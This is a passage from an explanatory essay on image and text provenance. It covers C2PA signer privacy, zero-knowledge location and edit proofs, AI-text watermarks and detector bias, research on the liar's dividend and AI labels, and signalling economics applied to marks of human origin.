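Suppose the photographer in the flooded high street keeps her name out of the record. Her camera still signs with a certificate, and if it uses the same one every time, anyone can tell that the pictures came from the same signer. Once she posts one of them under her name, people can attribute the rest to her. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, adds that the authority that issued a certificate can always recognise it.

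Times and places can also identify a photographer. WITNESS describes a government that collects manifests from a public store and maps an activist photographer's movements over several months, which is possible even if no single file is sensitive.

Even the name of the signing software can help identify who made a piece of content. For example, a human rights organisation might keep its name out of footage from a conflict zone, but the manifest still names the tool that signed it. If the organisation has openly signed other work with that tool and is known to operate in the area, people could link the footage to it. If the tool has 5,000 users worldwide but only six in the conflict zone, its name narrows the search to six people.

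Readers who check a picture may also leave a record, because a validator that looks up a certificate or stored manifest online can create a log of who checked which file, from where and when. WITNESS says that C2PA's specifications provide no consent mechanism or opt-out for this, whereas European websites must ask before setting tracking cookies.

Protecting a photographer's privacy can weaken her readers' privacy. Google's Pixel 10 signs each picture with a different certificate, so checking online whether a certificate has been revoked reveals to the server which picture the reader is viewing. Using downloaded revocation lists, as Golaszewski and colleagues recommend, would avoid this.

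### Where the picture was taken

The Pixel leaves the location outside the signature, so the photographer can delete it later, but this also let Golaszewski and colleagues insert a false one. If the camera signs the location together with the pixels, nobody can change it unnoticed, but the photographer can't remove it without breaking the hard binding.

C2PA lets a photographer or her newspaper redact a photo's location if the camera stores it as a separate assertion. They delete the assertion but leave its hash in the signed claim. The camera's signature still verifies because it covers only the hashes. Nobody can substitute a false location, because its hash wouldn't match the one in the claim.

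The World Privacy Forum notes that nobody can redact the record of actions such as crops and deletions, and that the new manifest must disclose any redaction. Redaction also doesn't remove information from copies that people have already downloaded.

The hash that remains after an assertion is removed can also reveal what was in it. If the camera records location to the nearest metre, a city ten kilometres across contains about 100 million possible locations. Someone who knows the rest of the assertion could hash it with each location and look for a match, which would take about ten seconds at ten million hashes a second. Software can prevent this by adding a random value to the assertion before hashing it, which C2PA allows.

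Redacting a photo's location to protect the photographer also removes evidence of where it was taken. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) proposes a way for a photographer to prove which country she was in without revealing the exact place. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data.

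Their proof shows that a hidden location lies within a distance R of a public point. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude, the program computes

a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2)

The hidden location is close enough if a is no greater than sin²(R/2E), where E is the Earth's radius. Proof systems of this kind work with additions and multiplications, so the researchers replaced the sines and cosines with polynomials. In 99% of tests at the scale of a country, this changed the calculated distance by no more than about 1.1 kilometres. A laptop took 0.64 seconds on average to make a proof and 0.22 to check one. Each proof was only 768 bytes.

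At 0.64 seconds, the proof would be fast enough for a newsroom, but that time probably leaves out a necessary step. The proof must also show that the hidden location is the one whose hash the camera signed. Otherwise, a propagandist could make up a location. Computing a standard SHA-256 hash inside such a proof takes tens of thousands of equations, and this proof has only 334, so a complete version would take longer.

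A proof like this could have helped with the videos of football fans that people passed off as protests in Albania. Showing that a video was filmed within 300 kilometres of Warsaw would have been enough to rule out Albania. However, a photographer would have to limit how many such proofs she gives. If two proofs place her within 50 kilometres of two different towns, she must have been where the circles overlap.

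### Hiding the signer

Removing the location doesn't hide the certificate. Paquin compares several ways to do that, and Apple uses another.

| Method | Can strangers link two pictures? | Can the issuer trace them? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary certificate | Yes | Yes | Least private |
| Self-made certificate | Yes, to a pseudonym | There is no issuer | No authority vouches for the signer |
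| New certificate for each picture | No | Yes | Far more certificates to issue |
| Apple's shared signature | No | Apple can trace them to a sensor | Everyone depends on Apple |
| Anonymous credential | No | No | Needs a change to the C2PA standard |
| Zero-knowledge proof about a certificate | No | No | Current validators can't read it |

Gregory praises the way Apple separates trust from identity, and notes that the system doesn't need the photographer's location either. But Apple keeps a private record of which sensor took each picture, and a government could try to make the company hand it over. In one of Paquin's examples, a news agency wants to avoid this kind of demand by being unable to identify its own photographer.

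The shared signature also hides a photographer only among other owners of the same phones. The cheapest model that can take a reference image costs $1,199, according to Apple, so in a poor town she may be the only person who has one.

An anonymous credential would suit Paquin's news agency better. The agency would use the BBS signature scheme to sign a digital membership card for each photographer. For each picture, the photographer's phone would use the card to generate a fresh proof of membership and tie it to the picture's hash. Readers would learn that one of the agency's photographers had signed the picture, but even the agency couldn't tell which one.

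Letting members of a group sign anonymously makes misconduct harder to deal with. If one of an agency's 200 members signs a fake, the agency can't find out who did it, and withdrawing every member's credential would punish 199 honest photographers. Some group signature schemes solve this by giving a manager a key that reveals the signer, but then a court or a secret police force can demand the key and use it to identify the people the agency wants to protect.

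Paquin's other option requires no changes to the camera or its certificate. The photographer signs as usual, then replaces the signature with a zero-knowledge proof that a listed authority had certified the signer. Paquin has built prototypes of both designs and argues for testing them now, before the industry settles on a single approach.

None of these methods hides every trace. Each camera sensor leaves a faint noise pattern in its pictures, and forensic examiners can use it to match two photographs to the same camera.

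### Editing a picture without showing the original

People in a photograph may need protection as well. If the photographer blurs a face in a picture of a protest before publishing it, the edit breaks the camera's hard binding. She could answer doubters by releasing the signed original, but that would show the face. An Apple reference image has the same drawback.

A zero-knowledge proof could show that the published picture is a blurred copy of a signed original that stays private. The proof has to establish that the hidden original has the hash the camera signed, and that applying the stated blur to it gives exactly the published picture. Readers then wouldn't have to trust the editing software, as they do with an ordinary C2PA edit history.

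Proofs about pixels take much longer than proofs about a location because a photograph contains millions of numbers. *ZK-IMG* (2022) reported that its fastest edit took 7.8 seconds to prove and 5.6 milliseconds to verify, and that a laptop could process HD images. A 48-megapixel photograph has at least 23 times as many pixels as an HD image. If the time grew in proportion, the fastest edit would take about three minutes to prove, and each additional edit would need its own proof. That wait is acceptable for an investigation but long for breaking news.

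*JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) reports that VerITAS, a later system, handles large images but needs a lot of computing power and bandwidth. The paper proposes a less demanding signature that survives cropping but no other kind of edit. In a simple version, the camera hashes each block of the picture separately and signs the list of hashes. An editor can then cut away the outer blocks and supply their hashes instead. The signature would stay valid if the photographer cropped out a bystander at the edge of the frame, but not if they blurred one in the middle.

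### People who can't sign

Many people can't sign their pictures because their phones are too old or the feature isn't available where they live. The iPhone 18 Pro is sold in Paris, but on 13 October photographers there still couldn't take reference images with it, according to the Dutch site appletips. Buying a professional camera isn't always enough either. The World Privacy Forum reports that one manufacturer planned to offer C2PA functions only to selected media outlets, under a separate licence.

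C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* warns that a market that pays more for credentialed work could exclude marginalised communities and small media outlets, which might lack the tools or be unable to use them consistently for privacy reasons. WITNESS expects that a significant share of online content will always lack traceable provenance.

A witness in danger may own a phone that can sign footage but be unable to use the feature safely. If a soldier searches her phone, the signed originals are evidence of where she has been. Leaving signing off keeps her safer but gives her less to show people who call her footage fake, and governments have the strongest reason to deny footage like hers.

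### Writers who use AI for help

Writers can end up with a watermark they didn't want when Claude translates or rewrites their work. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* gives the example of a researcher who isn't a native English speaker and asks Claude to put her own ideas into fluent English. Techdirt raises the same concern about some disabled people who rely on AI writing tools.

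In these cases the watermark is accurate, but people may read too much into it. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that some fiction writers fear for their reputations. It blames social norms more than Anthropic, which has been open about what the mark means. That is fair to Anthropic, but a novelist's reputation can still suffer if a publisher assumes the worst.

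Suppose 50 students at a university have Claude write their essays, and another 100 write their own in another language and have Claude translate them. A perfect detector of Claude's text would flag all 150, even though two thirds of them did their own thinking. That proportion might be even higher in practice, because students who cheat have a reason to run their essays through a paraphraser and the others don't. The organisations that can apply to use Anthropic's text detector, such as schools and the police, are also the ones that can do a writer the most harm.

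Ordinary AI detectors can make a different mistake, flagging people who used no AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test of seven early detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays but were almost perfect on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. They tended to flag predictable wording, which can result from the smaller vocabulary people often use when writing in a second language.

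When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. Those students could therefore avoid a false accusation by using AI, but today's watermarked chatbots would then mark their essays as AI-generated.

Detectors have changed since then. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum. Turnitin sells a detector to schools, so it has an obvious interest in that result. The paper also cites anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

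*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested commercial detectors on published abstracts and found that they penalised acceptable AI-assisted editing, which adds to the risk for English learners who translate with AI. The detectors also missed synthetic text after a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI writing, had reworked it. The paper recommends clear rules on AI use and evidence of how a student worked, instead of relying on a detector's score alone. For students who translate their work, drafts in their first language would be good evidence, but they would need to know to keep them.

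### Whether signing stays voluntary

Defenders of signing can answer most privacy objections by pointing out that it is voluntary. C2PA's specifications call for creators to control whether their identity and location go into the record, and Apple's feature is off until the photographer turns it on. Someone in danger can still publish an unsigned photograph, and seems no worse off than before signing existed.

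This is a good defence while few pictures carry signatures. It weakens as more people sign theirs, because her unsigned picture becomes less believable although she has done nothing differently. An electoral researcher who used C2PA on an observation mission told the World Privacy Forum that warnings about content of "unknown" origin would confuse people and cause distrust.

Paquin compares this to the web's move from HTTP to HTTPS, the encrypted version that requires a certificate. Most websites didn't have to adopt HTTPS, but browsers began to label sites without it "not secure", and a shop could hardly leave that warning on its payment page. He can imagine platforms similarly flagging or prioritising verified pictures. The pressure to adopt HTTPS did little harm to website owners, since they could get certificates free and without giving a name. Similar pressure would harm a photographer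 much more if the only accepted certificates could identify her.

Businesses can apply pressure too. The filmmaker's distributors required C2PA, so she had to use it or lose the contract. WITNESS warns that governments could go further by making journalists register their identity with a national authority before their work could carry verified credentials, and that this would need no change to C2PA's specifications. California's law is much milder, since the disclosure it requires from cameras identifies the device and the time but not the photographer.

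The argument that signing is voluntary would be stronger if people could sign pictures without identifying themselves. Anonymous credentials would allow that, but only if validators accept them. C2PA would therefore need to support them before platforms start penalising unsigned pictures.

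## Whether proof of origin changes belief and weakens false denials

The pressure on witnesses to sign their pictures depends on how people react to a credential or its absence. Signing began as a way to answer people who called real footage fake. Researchers have tested parts of that idea, mostly with labels and mock-ups because few people see real credentials.

### The liar's dividend

Suppose the mayor of the flooded town had cancelled repairs to its drains. He can call the photographer's picture AI-generated instead of faking one of a dry high street, and people who know how good image generators are may believe him. Chesney and Citron (2019) called this benefit the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*, and pointed out that it grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. A campaign that teaches voters to be wary of fake videos therefore also helps a politician caught in a real one. They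 thought it riskier for a liar to answer true evidence with doctored footage, because somebody could expose the forgery.

Politicians used this defence before AI fakes were convincing. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, in *Liar's Dividend*, give the example of Jim Fouts, an American mayor who in 2017 dismissed recordings of himself insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. They also mention Gabon, where allegations that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped to set off a failed coup in 2019. Later forensic tests found no evidence that the video was fake.

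In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake the crowd that met her plane in Detroit. Thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it, so journalists could refute him without signed files. In Gabon there was one official video of a man few people had seen for months. A signature is most useful in cases like that, where nobody else has a recording to compare.

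### How well false denials work

Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each used four real scandals, two involving Democrats and two involving Republicans, in which a former politician had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Participants read a transcript, though in two of the experiments some watched the video instead. Some then saw a false denial written by the researchers. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

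The researchers asked whether participants would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table shows how much more support the politician received after a denial than after silence, in standard deviations. Political psychologists regard 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
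| My opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44% of those who read the transcript but no reply said they wouldn't support the politician. Among those who also read a denial, the figure was between 32% and 34%.

The denials mostly failed when there was video. The exception came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high. By then, the share of people who knew nothing about deepfakes had also dropped from 22% to 8%. The researchers couldn't tell whether either factor mattered. The comparison between text and video is also imperfect, because the politician called the video a deepfake but called the written story false and misleading, a denial that may be easier to believe.

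Blaming misinformation may also add little to an ordinary denial. In one text-only experiment, support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after such a claim than after an apology. It was 0.06 higher than after a plain "I didn't say it", a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Video generators have improved a lot since 2022. *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a newer test, from early 2024, with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Participants watched a real clip of one of two American state legislators slurring through a speech and were told that the speaker was allegedly drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology.

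That difference is about one standard deviation, far larger than any in the American experiments. But an apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so much of the gap may come from the confession. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can't separate the effect of the confession from that of the denial. In the researchers' analysis, suspicion that the video was fake explained only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference.

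Participants rated the video from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided. Even in the apology group, where the politician had just admitted that the video was real, one of the two clips averaged 4.09. It averaged 5.21 after the deepfake claim. Most participants were young and judging foreign politicians they didn't know, so voters might judge their own representatives differently. Still, the result suggests that video no longer protects the truth as well as it seemed to in 2021.

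### What a credential does to belief

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng et al., 2023) used an imitation of Twitter to test how credentials affect people's judgement. In the study, 595 people in the United States and Britain rated nine posts, first without credentials and then with them. Clicking an icon on a picture opened a panel that showed who had signed the picture, when, and how they had edited it.

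About half of the participants saw only intact records. The rest saw a mixture that included incomplete and invalid records. An incomplete record can have an innocent cause, such as an edit in a program that doesn't support C2PA. The table shows the average change in trust, on a five-point scale, after the credentials appeared.

| Record | Picture matches the claim about it | Picture doesn't match |
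|---|---|---|
| Intact, and so are all the others | +0.05 (could be chance) | −0.24 |
| Intact, among damaged ones | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

Credentials helped people most with misleading composites, which combine parts of several pictures. When the panel showed the original pictures, belief in the false claims fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points. Credentials helped honest photographers much less, and true pictures gained no measurable trust when every record was intact.

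A damaged record lowered people's belief in true pictures far more than an intact record raised it. People took a warning about the record as a warning about the picture, and one participant liked the change of colour because it suggested "a problem with the image". An ordinary website is more likely than a forger to damage the flood photographer's record. If the site resizes her picture, keeps the manifest and then displays "invalid", she may be worse off than if it had deleted the record. Damaging a record also takes no skill, and Feng et al. warn that attackers could do it on purpose to make true pictures look suspicious.

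The experiment probably overstated the effect of credentials, because participants had seen an explanation of the icon beforehand. Participants also always saw the version without credentials first, so some of the change could have come from seeing a post twice.

### What AI labels do to everything else

Most people are more likely to see an AI label than a camera's credential. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested AI labels on 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Everyone judged the same 24 posts, which paired true and false claims with real and AI-generated pictures. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture was labeled and 82.1% when it wasn't.

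Despite that small gain, people who saw labels were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels. They were less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. The second effect is more serious, because real pictures with false captions are the most common kind of visual misinformation that X's users report.

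Accurate labels didn't earn much confidence either. In one group every label was correct, yet 67% of participants said they had noticed AI pictures without a label, and 49% said they had noticed real pictures with a wrong one, though the question encouraged suspicion. People would be receptive to a politician's claim that a platform had mislabelled something. Even so, about three quarters of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

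Labels on text seem to have less effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* reports a 2025 experiment on a representative sample of British adults, in which a label made an article seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans. Most believed the labels, but policy arguments persuaded them just as well with an AI label as without one. This is reasonable, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, whereas a news photograph is evidence only if a camera took it.

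### The implied truth effect

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation, from research on fact-checking, for why labels on AI pictures would make people more willing to believe real ones. The researchers showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. These participants believed the headlines with warnings a little less than participants who saw no warnings did, but they believed the other headlines more. Some had apparently assumed that a headline without a warning had passed a check.

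When fact-checkers mark only false headlines, readers have some reason to find the unmarked ones more credible. Suppose there are 50 true and 50 false headlines, and fact-checkers examine 40% of each without making a mistake. If they mark only the false ones, 50 true and 30 false headlines remain unmarked. An unmarked headline then has a 62.5% chance of being true, up from 50%, but the 30 false ones also gain credibility.

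Marking true headlines as well removes the effect. In the example, 30 true and 30 false headlines would remain unmarked, so an unmarked headline would again have a 50% chance of being true. Pennycook and colleagues confirmed this in a second experiment, which measured 1,568 people's willingness to share headlines. When some true headlines carried a "TRUE" stamp, the implied truth effect disappeared and reversed slightly.

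AI labels work similarly. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments on 11,044 people, in which labels on some AI pictures made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic. AI companies now mark far more of their output than camera makers do, and IPTC found manifests in only about half a percent of news pictures. For now, AI labels in a feed probably make every unlabelled fake somewhat more credible. Signing more real photographs would weaken this effect, which is a good reason to combine signing with AI labels.

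### When the mayor calls the picture fake

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2026 model that quantifies the liar's dividend on a genuine recording as the probability a viewer should still assign to its being fake after making whatever checks she can. If the flood picture has a valid manifest, the mayor's dividend in the model is zero, because the model assumes that nobody can forge a manifest. Adam Horshack's flying pug shows that this assumption is too strong, but a signature would still make the picture much harder for the mayor to deny credibly.

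A signature would also force him to tell a more specific lie, which is easier to check than a general remark about AI. He could no longer say that AI had generated the picture, so he might say that it showed last year's flood, or that she had photographed a screen. The signed time could refute the first claim, and the original file or a neighbour's picture might refute the second.

None of the experiments above tested a denial against a signed recording. The closest evidence is from one of Schiff and colleagues' text experiments, where some participants read a fact check after the denial. The denial alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, and the fact check removed that gain. This is only weak evidence because the gain was so small. A fact check also states plainly that the politician is wrong, while viewers would have to infer that from a credential.

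If the photographer didn't sign, the model predicts that the mayor's dividend will rise as other people sign their pictures. By the calculation for missing credentials, the rise is large only when most genuine pictures arrive signed, but a detector can reduce it. If 90 genuine and 100 fake recordings were all unsigned, the dividend on each genuine one would be 53% with no other information. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings would pass about 86 genuine ones and 10 fakes, cutting the dividend to about 10%. If it caught only 39% of fakes, as the detector RINE did with recent images, the dividend would still be 42%.

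People already doubt some genuine pictures even when nobody has falsely called them fake. Adena and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph from a news agency or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Those who believed they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter or rate the outlet highly, even when the photograph was real. Some versions credited the agency or labelled the AI image, but this did little to correct these mistakes. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, a 2026 study of Sudan, describes people who reject true material as fake because it doesn't suit them, which can happen without a false denial from anyone else.

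The experiments give some reason to hope that committed partisans will accept a signature, though they seem the least likely to do so. The warnings that Pennycook and colleagues tested worked particularly well on headlines that suited the reader's own politics. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) used real and fake statements by Joe Biden, and the labels helped his critics most, although those critics had the most reason to want the damaging fakes to be true.

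False denials also work across party lines. When a politician blamed opponents for a scandal reported in text, support rose by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing party. The politician's own party moved from neutrality to support, but the opposing party moved only from strong to milder opposition.

A signature may also fail with partisans because their support for a politician can change without their belief in a scandal changing. In three of the five American experiments, denials won support without clearly reducing belief in the scandal. A later experiment used a more precise question, whether the politician had really said the words, and denials reduced the share who believed it from 44% to about 36%, so the earlier questions may have been too vague. But Schiff and colleagues also suggest that a denial can make a politician look strong, or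 show that he shares voters' distrust of the media. Voters who like the mayor for fighting back may already know that the street flooded, in which case they would learn nothing new from a valid signature.

### Who opens a credential?

All of this assumes that people look at credentials. There are few figures on how often people open one on a real platform, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. A couple of participants in the imitation Twitter said they would have missed the icon without the explanation. Many members of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' discussion groups hadn't noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite research showing that people typically spend only a few seconds on a post, which is too little time to read an edit history. Young and colleagues still list how people respond to a mixture of signed and unsigned content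 as a research question.

In a feed, a credential has to work at a glance, but people who only glance at it confuse a faulty record with a false picture. The signer's name may be the most useful detail to show. One participant in Feng et al.'s experiment said that seeing a reputable news organisation's name had helped greatly in deciding which pictures were real. Readers who rely on the name are still judging sources, but with some protection against impostors.

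A picture editor has the time and a professional reason to open the full record, so an incomplete one needn't count against the picture. Her check also benefits every reader who trusts the newspaper, including those who would never click an icon. It won't convince the mayor's supporters if they distrust the newspaper too.

Unlike a reader or an editor, a court can make the person in a recording answer under oath. In 2023, lawyers for a family suing Tesla over a fatal crash wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on the safety of the company's self-driving features. Tesla objected that Musk, because he was famous, was the subject of many deepfakes. The judge called this argument deeply troubling and provisionally ordered Musk to testify about whether he had made the statements.

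US federal courts also use hashes to authenticate copies of digital files. Since December 2017, their rules have let a qualified person certify a copy in writing, typically by matching its hash to the original's, although the other side can still challenge it. A C2PA manifest could extend that check back to the moment of capture. But trials often happen years after the event, and the signed election image from Arizona stopped passing its checks within about a year. A lawyer relying on such a file would have to explain to a jury why a genuine picture had failed verification.

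## When a mark of human origin stays honest

A mark that makes people believe something or pay more for it is also worth putting on a fake. If picture agencies paid extra for signed photographs, forgers would want signatures, and if readers paid extra for human writing, people would label chatbot essays as human. Economists and biologists have long studied the general problem of when to believe a signal from someone who could gain by lying.

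### A market with no signal

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes what happens when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. In its example, the seller of a used car knows whether it is a "lemon", but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, and buyers offer even less.

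In his model, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car of quality x at x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car should find a buyer. But at a price of p, only owners who value their cars below p will sell. The average quality on offer is p/2, which buyers value at only 0.75p. They won't pay p for that, whatever p is, so nobody sells a car.

Human writers could be driven out of the market if readers can't tell their work from a machine's. Suppose readers will pay $200 for an essay by a person and nothing for a machine's, since they could get one from a chatbot themselves. A writer needs $150 to cover her labour. If readers know only that 80% of the essays on sale are human, they will pay up to $160 for any of them, and she can keep working. If a flood of machine essays cuts the human share to 60%, they will pay only $120. Human writers then stop selling, which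 leaves only machine essays that nobody will pay for.

Akerlof regarded this loss of honest business as the major cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose. He noted that guarantees, licences and brand names can help prevent it. A brand name also lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying from the company again.

### When a diploma is believable

Sellers can also try to prove their quality. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when an employer can rely on such proof, using education as his main example. Some workers in his model produce 1 unit and others 2, and education doesn't change that. To get an amount of education y, the less productive workers spend y in money, time and effort combined, while the more productive ones spend only y/2.

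The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't get that education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive ones will if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold if y* is between 1 and 2. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable situation in which the two groups behave differently, so the employer can tell them apart.

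Education can be an expensive way for an employer to find out which workers are more productive. If y*, the level of education required for the higher wage, is 1.5, the more productive workers are left with 1.25 after paying for their education, and the others get 1. If the groups were equal in size and nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone 1.5, and both groups would be better off.

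The signal could still work if education became cheaper. If education cost both groups a tenth as much, the employer could set the education requirement, y*, between 10 and 20. But if it cost both groups the same amount, any y* that deterred the less productive workers would also deter the more productive ones. A new technology therefore threatens a signal most when it most helps the people who used to find the signal hardest to send.

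### Peacocks and sparrows

Biologists reached a similar idea by studying animals. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, argued that a peacock's long tail makes him easier for predators to see and catch, so a peacock who survives with one must be in good condition. He called the tail a handicap and thought such tests "exclude bluff". He later extended the principle to human language and art, according to *The Handicap Principle*, a critical history of the idea.

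*Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) put the argument into mathematics. In one example, a male's chance of survival is his quality raised to the power a, where a is how much he advertises. Raising a from 1 to 2 cuts a strong male's chance by a fifth, from 0.8 to 0.64, and a weak male's by four fifths, from 0.2 to 0.04. Grafen concluded that stable signals must be honest, must handicap the signaller, and must handicap worse signallers more.

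Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) showed in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* that honest animals don't have to waste anything to be believed. In their simplest model, an animal can signal any quality up to its real one without losing anything, but dies if it claims more. Every animal then tells the truth and loses nothing. Less drastic penalties also work if they rise steeply enough just beyond the truth. Honesty therefore depends on a heavy penalty for lying, and telling the truth can take almost no resources.

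Male sparrows have black bibs that show how well they fight, though not all biologists accept this example. A bib takes very few resources to grow, but other sparrows can test its owner by starting a fight, and they attack bluffers. A peahen can't test a peacock like this, because the quality of his genes shows only later, in her chicks. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict that signals will take few resources to produce when both sides want the same thing or the receiver can check the claim, and many resources otherwise.

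They also explain why signals that rely on being hard to produce may not last. Senders benefit from finding easier ways to produce the same signal, and enough of these shortcuts can destroy it. Punishment is more durable because receivers control it and have little reason to reduce the penalty for lying. A language model is an extreme shortcut for any signal that depends on the effort of writing.

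Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, reject the handicap principle completely. They say that Grafen misinterpreted his own model, in which a weak male stays honest because he would lose more than he gained by exaggerating. They prefer to talk about trade-offs, since a loss deters nobody if the gain is larger, and they expect deception when good and bad signallers face the same trade-off. As evidence, they cite an experiment with human participants, *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, but Számadó is an author of both papers, so the experiment isn't independent support.

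According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Zachar suggests asking what a particular sender would lose by faking a signal, including the chance to do something else instead. The answer is very different for a photograph than for an essay.

### The forger's break-even point

A signed photograph is close to the ideal that Lachmann and colleagues describe. An honest photographer with a suitable camera can sign another picture with almost no effort, while a forger first has to break into a device. After one break-in, though, the forger can sign fakes until somebody revokes the certificate.

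Suppose a signature adds v to the price of a picture, breaking the device costs K, and the forger expects to pay a penalty of F. If he sells n fakes, his profit is nv − K − F. He breaks even at (K + F)/v fakes and makes money after that unless revocation comes first. If K is $50,000, F is zero and v is $5, he breaks even at 10,000 fakes.

A photographer who sells 20 pictures a day would need 500 days to sell 10,000. A forger with an image generator doesn't have to wait for events to photograph. If he can find buyers for 1,000 fakes a day, he reaches 10,000 sales and breaks even in ten days, or in one day if he can sell 10,000 a day. Scale therefore favours the forger, because he spreads the cost of one break-in over every fake he sells. Fast revocation protects honest photographers by reducing the number of fakes he can sell. Nikon took weeks to revoke its certificates after a photographer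 exposed the flaw in the Z6 III, and some validators didn't check for the revocation.

An expected penalty of $50,000 would double the break-even point to 20,000 fakes, but a forger who uses a false name in another country may expect no penalty. A limit on sales per device would be more reliable. If agencies bought no more than 5,000 pictures from one device, the forger could earn only $25,000 from a break-in that cost him $50,000, even if nobody caught him. The agencies would need the manufacturers' help to enforce the limit for Pixels and iPhones, because those phones hide which device took a picture.

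The cost of breaking in may also fall quickly. If the first forger sells his method to others for $500, each buyer breaks even after 100 fakes. A forger who photographs a screen doesn't need to break anything, but he has to set up each shot. If each setup costs him c, his profit on n fakes worth v each is n(v − c) − K − F, where K and F are fixed costs. When c is greater than v, every fake he sells adds to his loss. A small cost on every fake can therefore stop mass forgery better than a large cost at the start, unless the forger automates the work.

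None of this protects against a single valuable fake. In the formula, v is what the lie is worth to the liar, which may be far more than the price of a picture. A speculator might make $1 million by using a fake photograph of a factory fire to push down a company's shares. He would recover his $50,000 with the first picture, and revoking the certificate the next day would be too late. Editors should therefore be more reluctant to rely on a signature alone when a picture is important.

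Very fast revocation also has a drawback, since a company that acts within hours will sometimes revoke an honest photographer's certificate. Lachmann and colleagues describe the same problem in animals. Receivers that sometimes misread signals will punish some honest senders, so even honest signaling becomes risky.

### Why text needs a penalty

An honest writer spends $150 worth of labour on an essay, while a liar can generate one with a chatbot for almost nothing. Both can then add the words "written by a person". In Spence's model, the better worker can send the signal at lower cost, but here the liar can. Text also has no sensor that could certify its origin, so only the risk of punishment can deter the liar.

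As with the newspaper's false front-page story, lying is unprofitable when the chance of exposure, p, times the penalty, F, is greater than the gain, v. With a premium of $200 and a 2% chance of exposure per essay, the penalty must exceed $10,000. A liar would sell about 50 essays on average before being caught, earning $10,000 in premiums, so a smaller penalty would still leave him with a profit.

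*Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple model. Its agents don't remember anyone's past behaviour, but they are willing to punish those who deceive them. If the punishment is harsh enough, signals generally become reliable. Otherwise, some deception persists.

A mark can survive some lying. If the penalty is $8,000 and a liar therefore expects to lose $160 per essay, liars will keep joining the market until the price of a marked essay falls to $160, when 80% of marked essays are human. Honest writers still make $10 on each essay, so they stay. If the penalty were only $5,000, liars would keep joining until the price fell to $100. Honest writers would leave before that, at $150, and the market would fail in the way Akerlof described.

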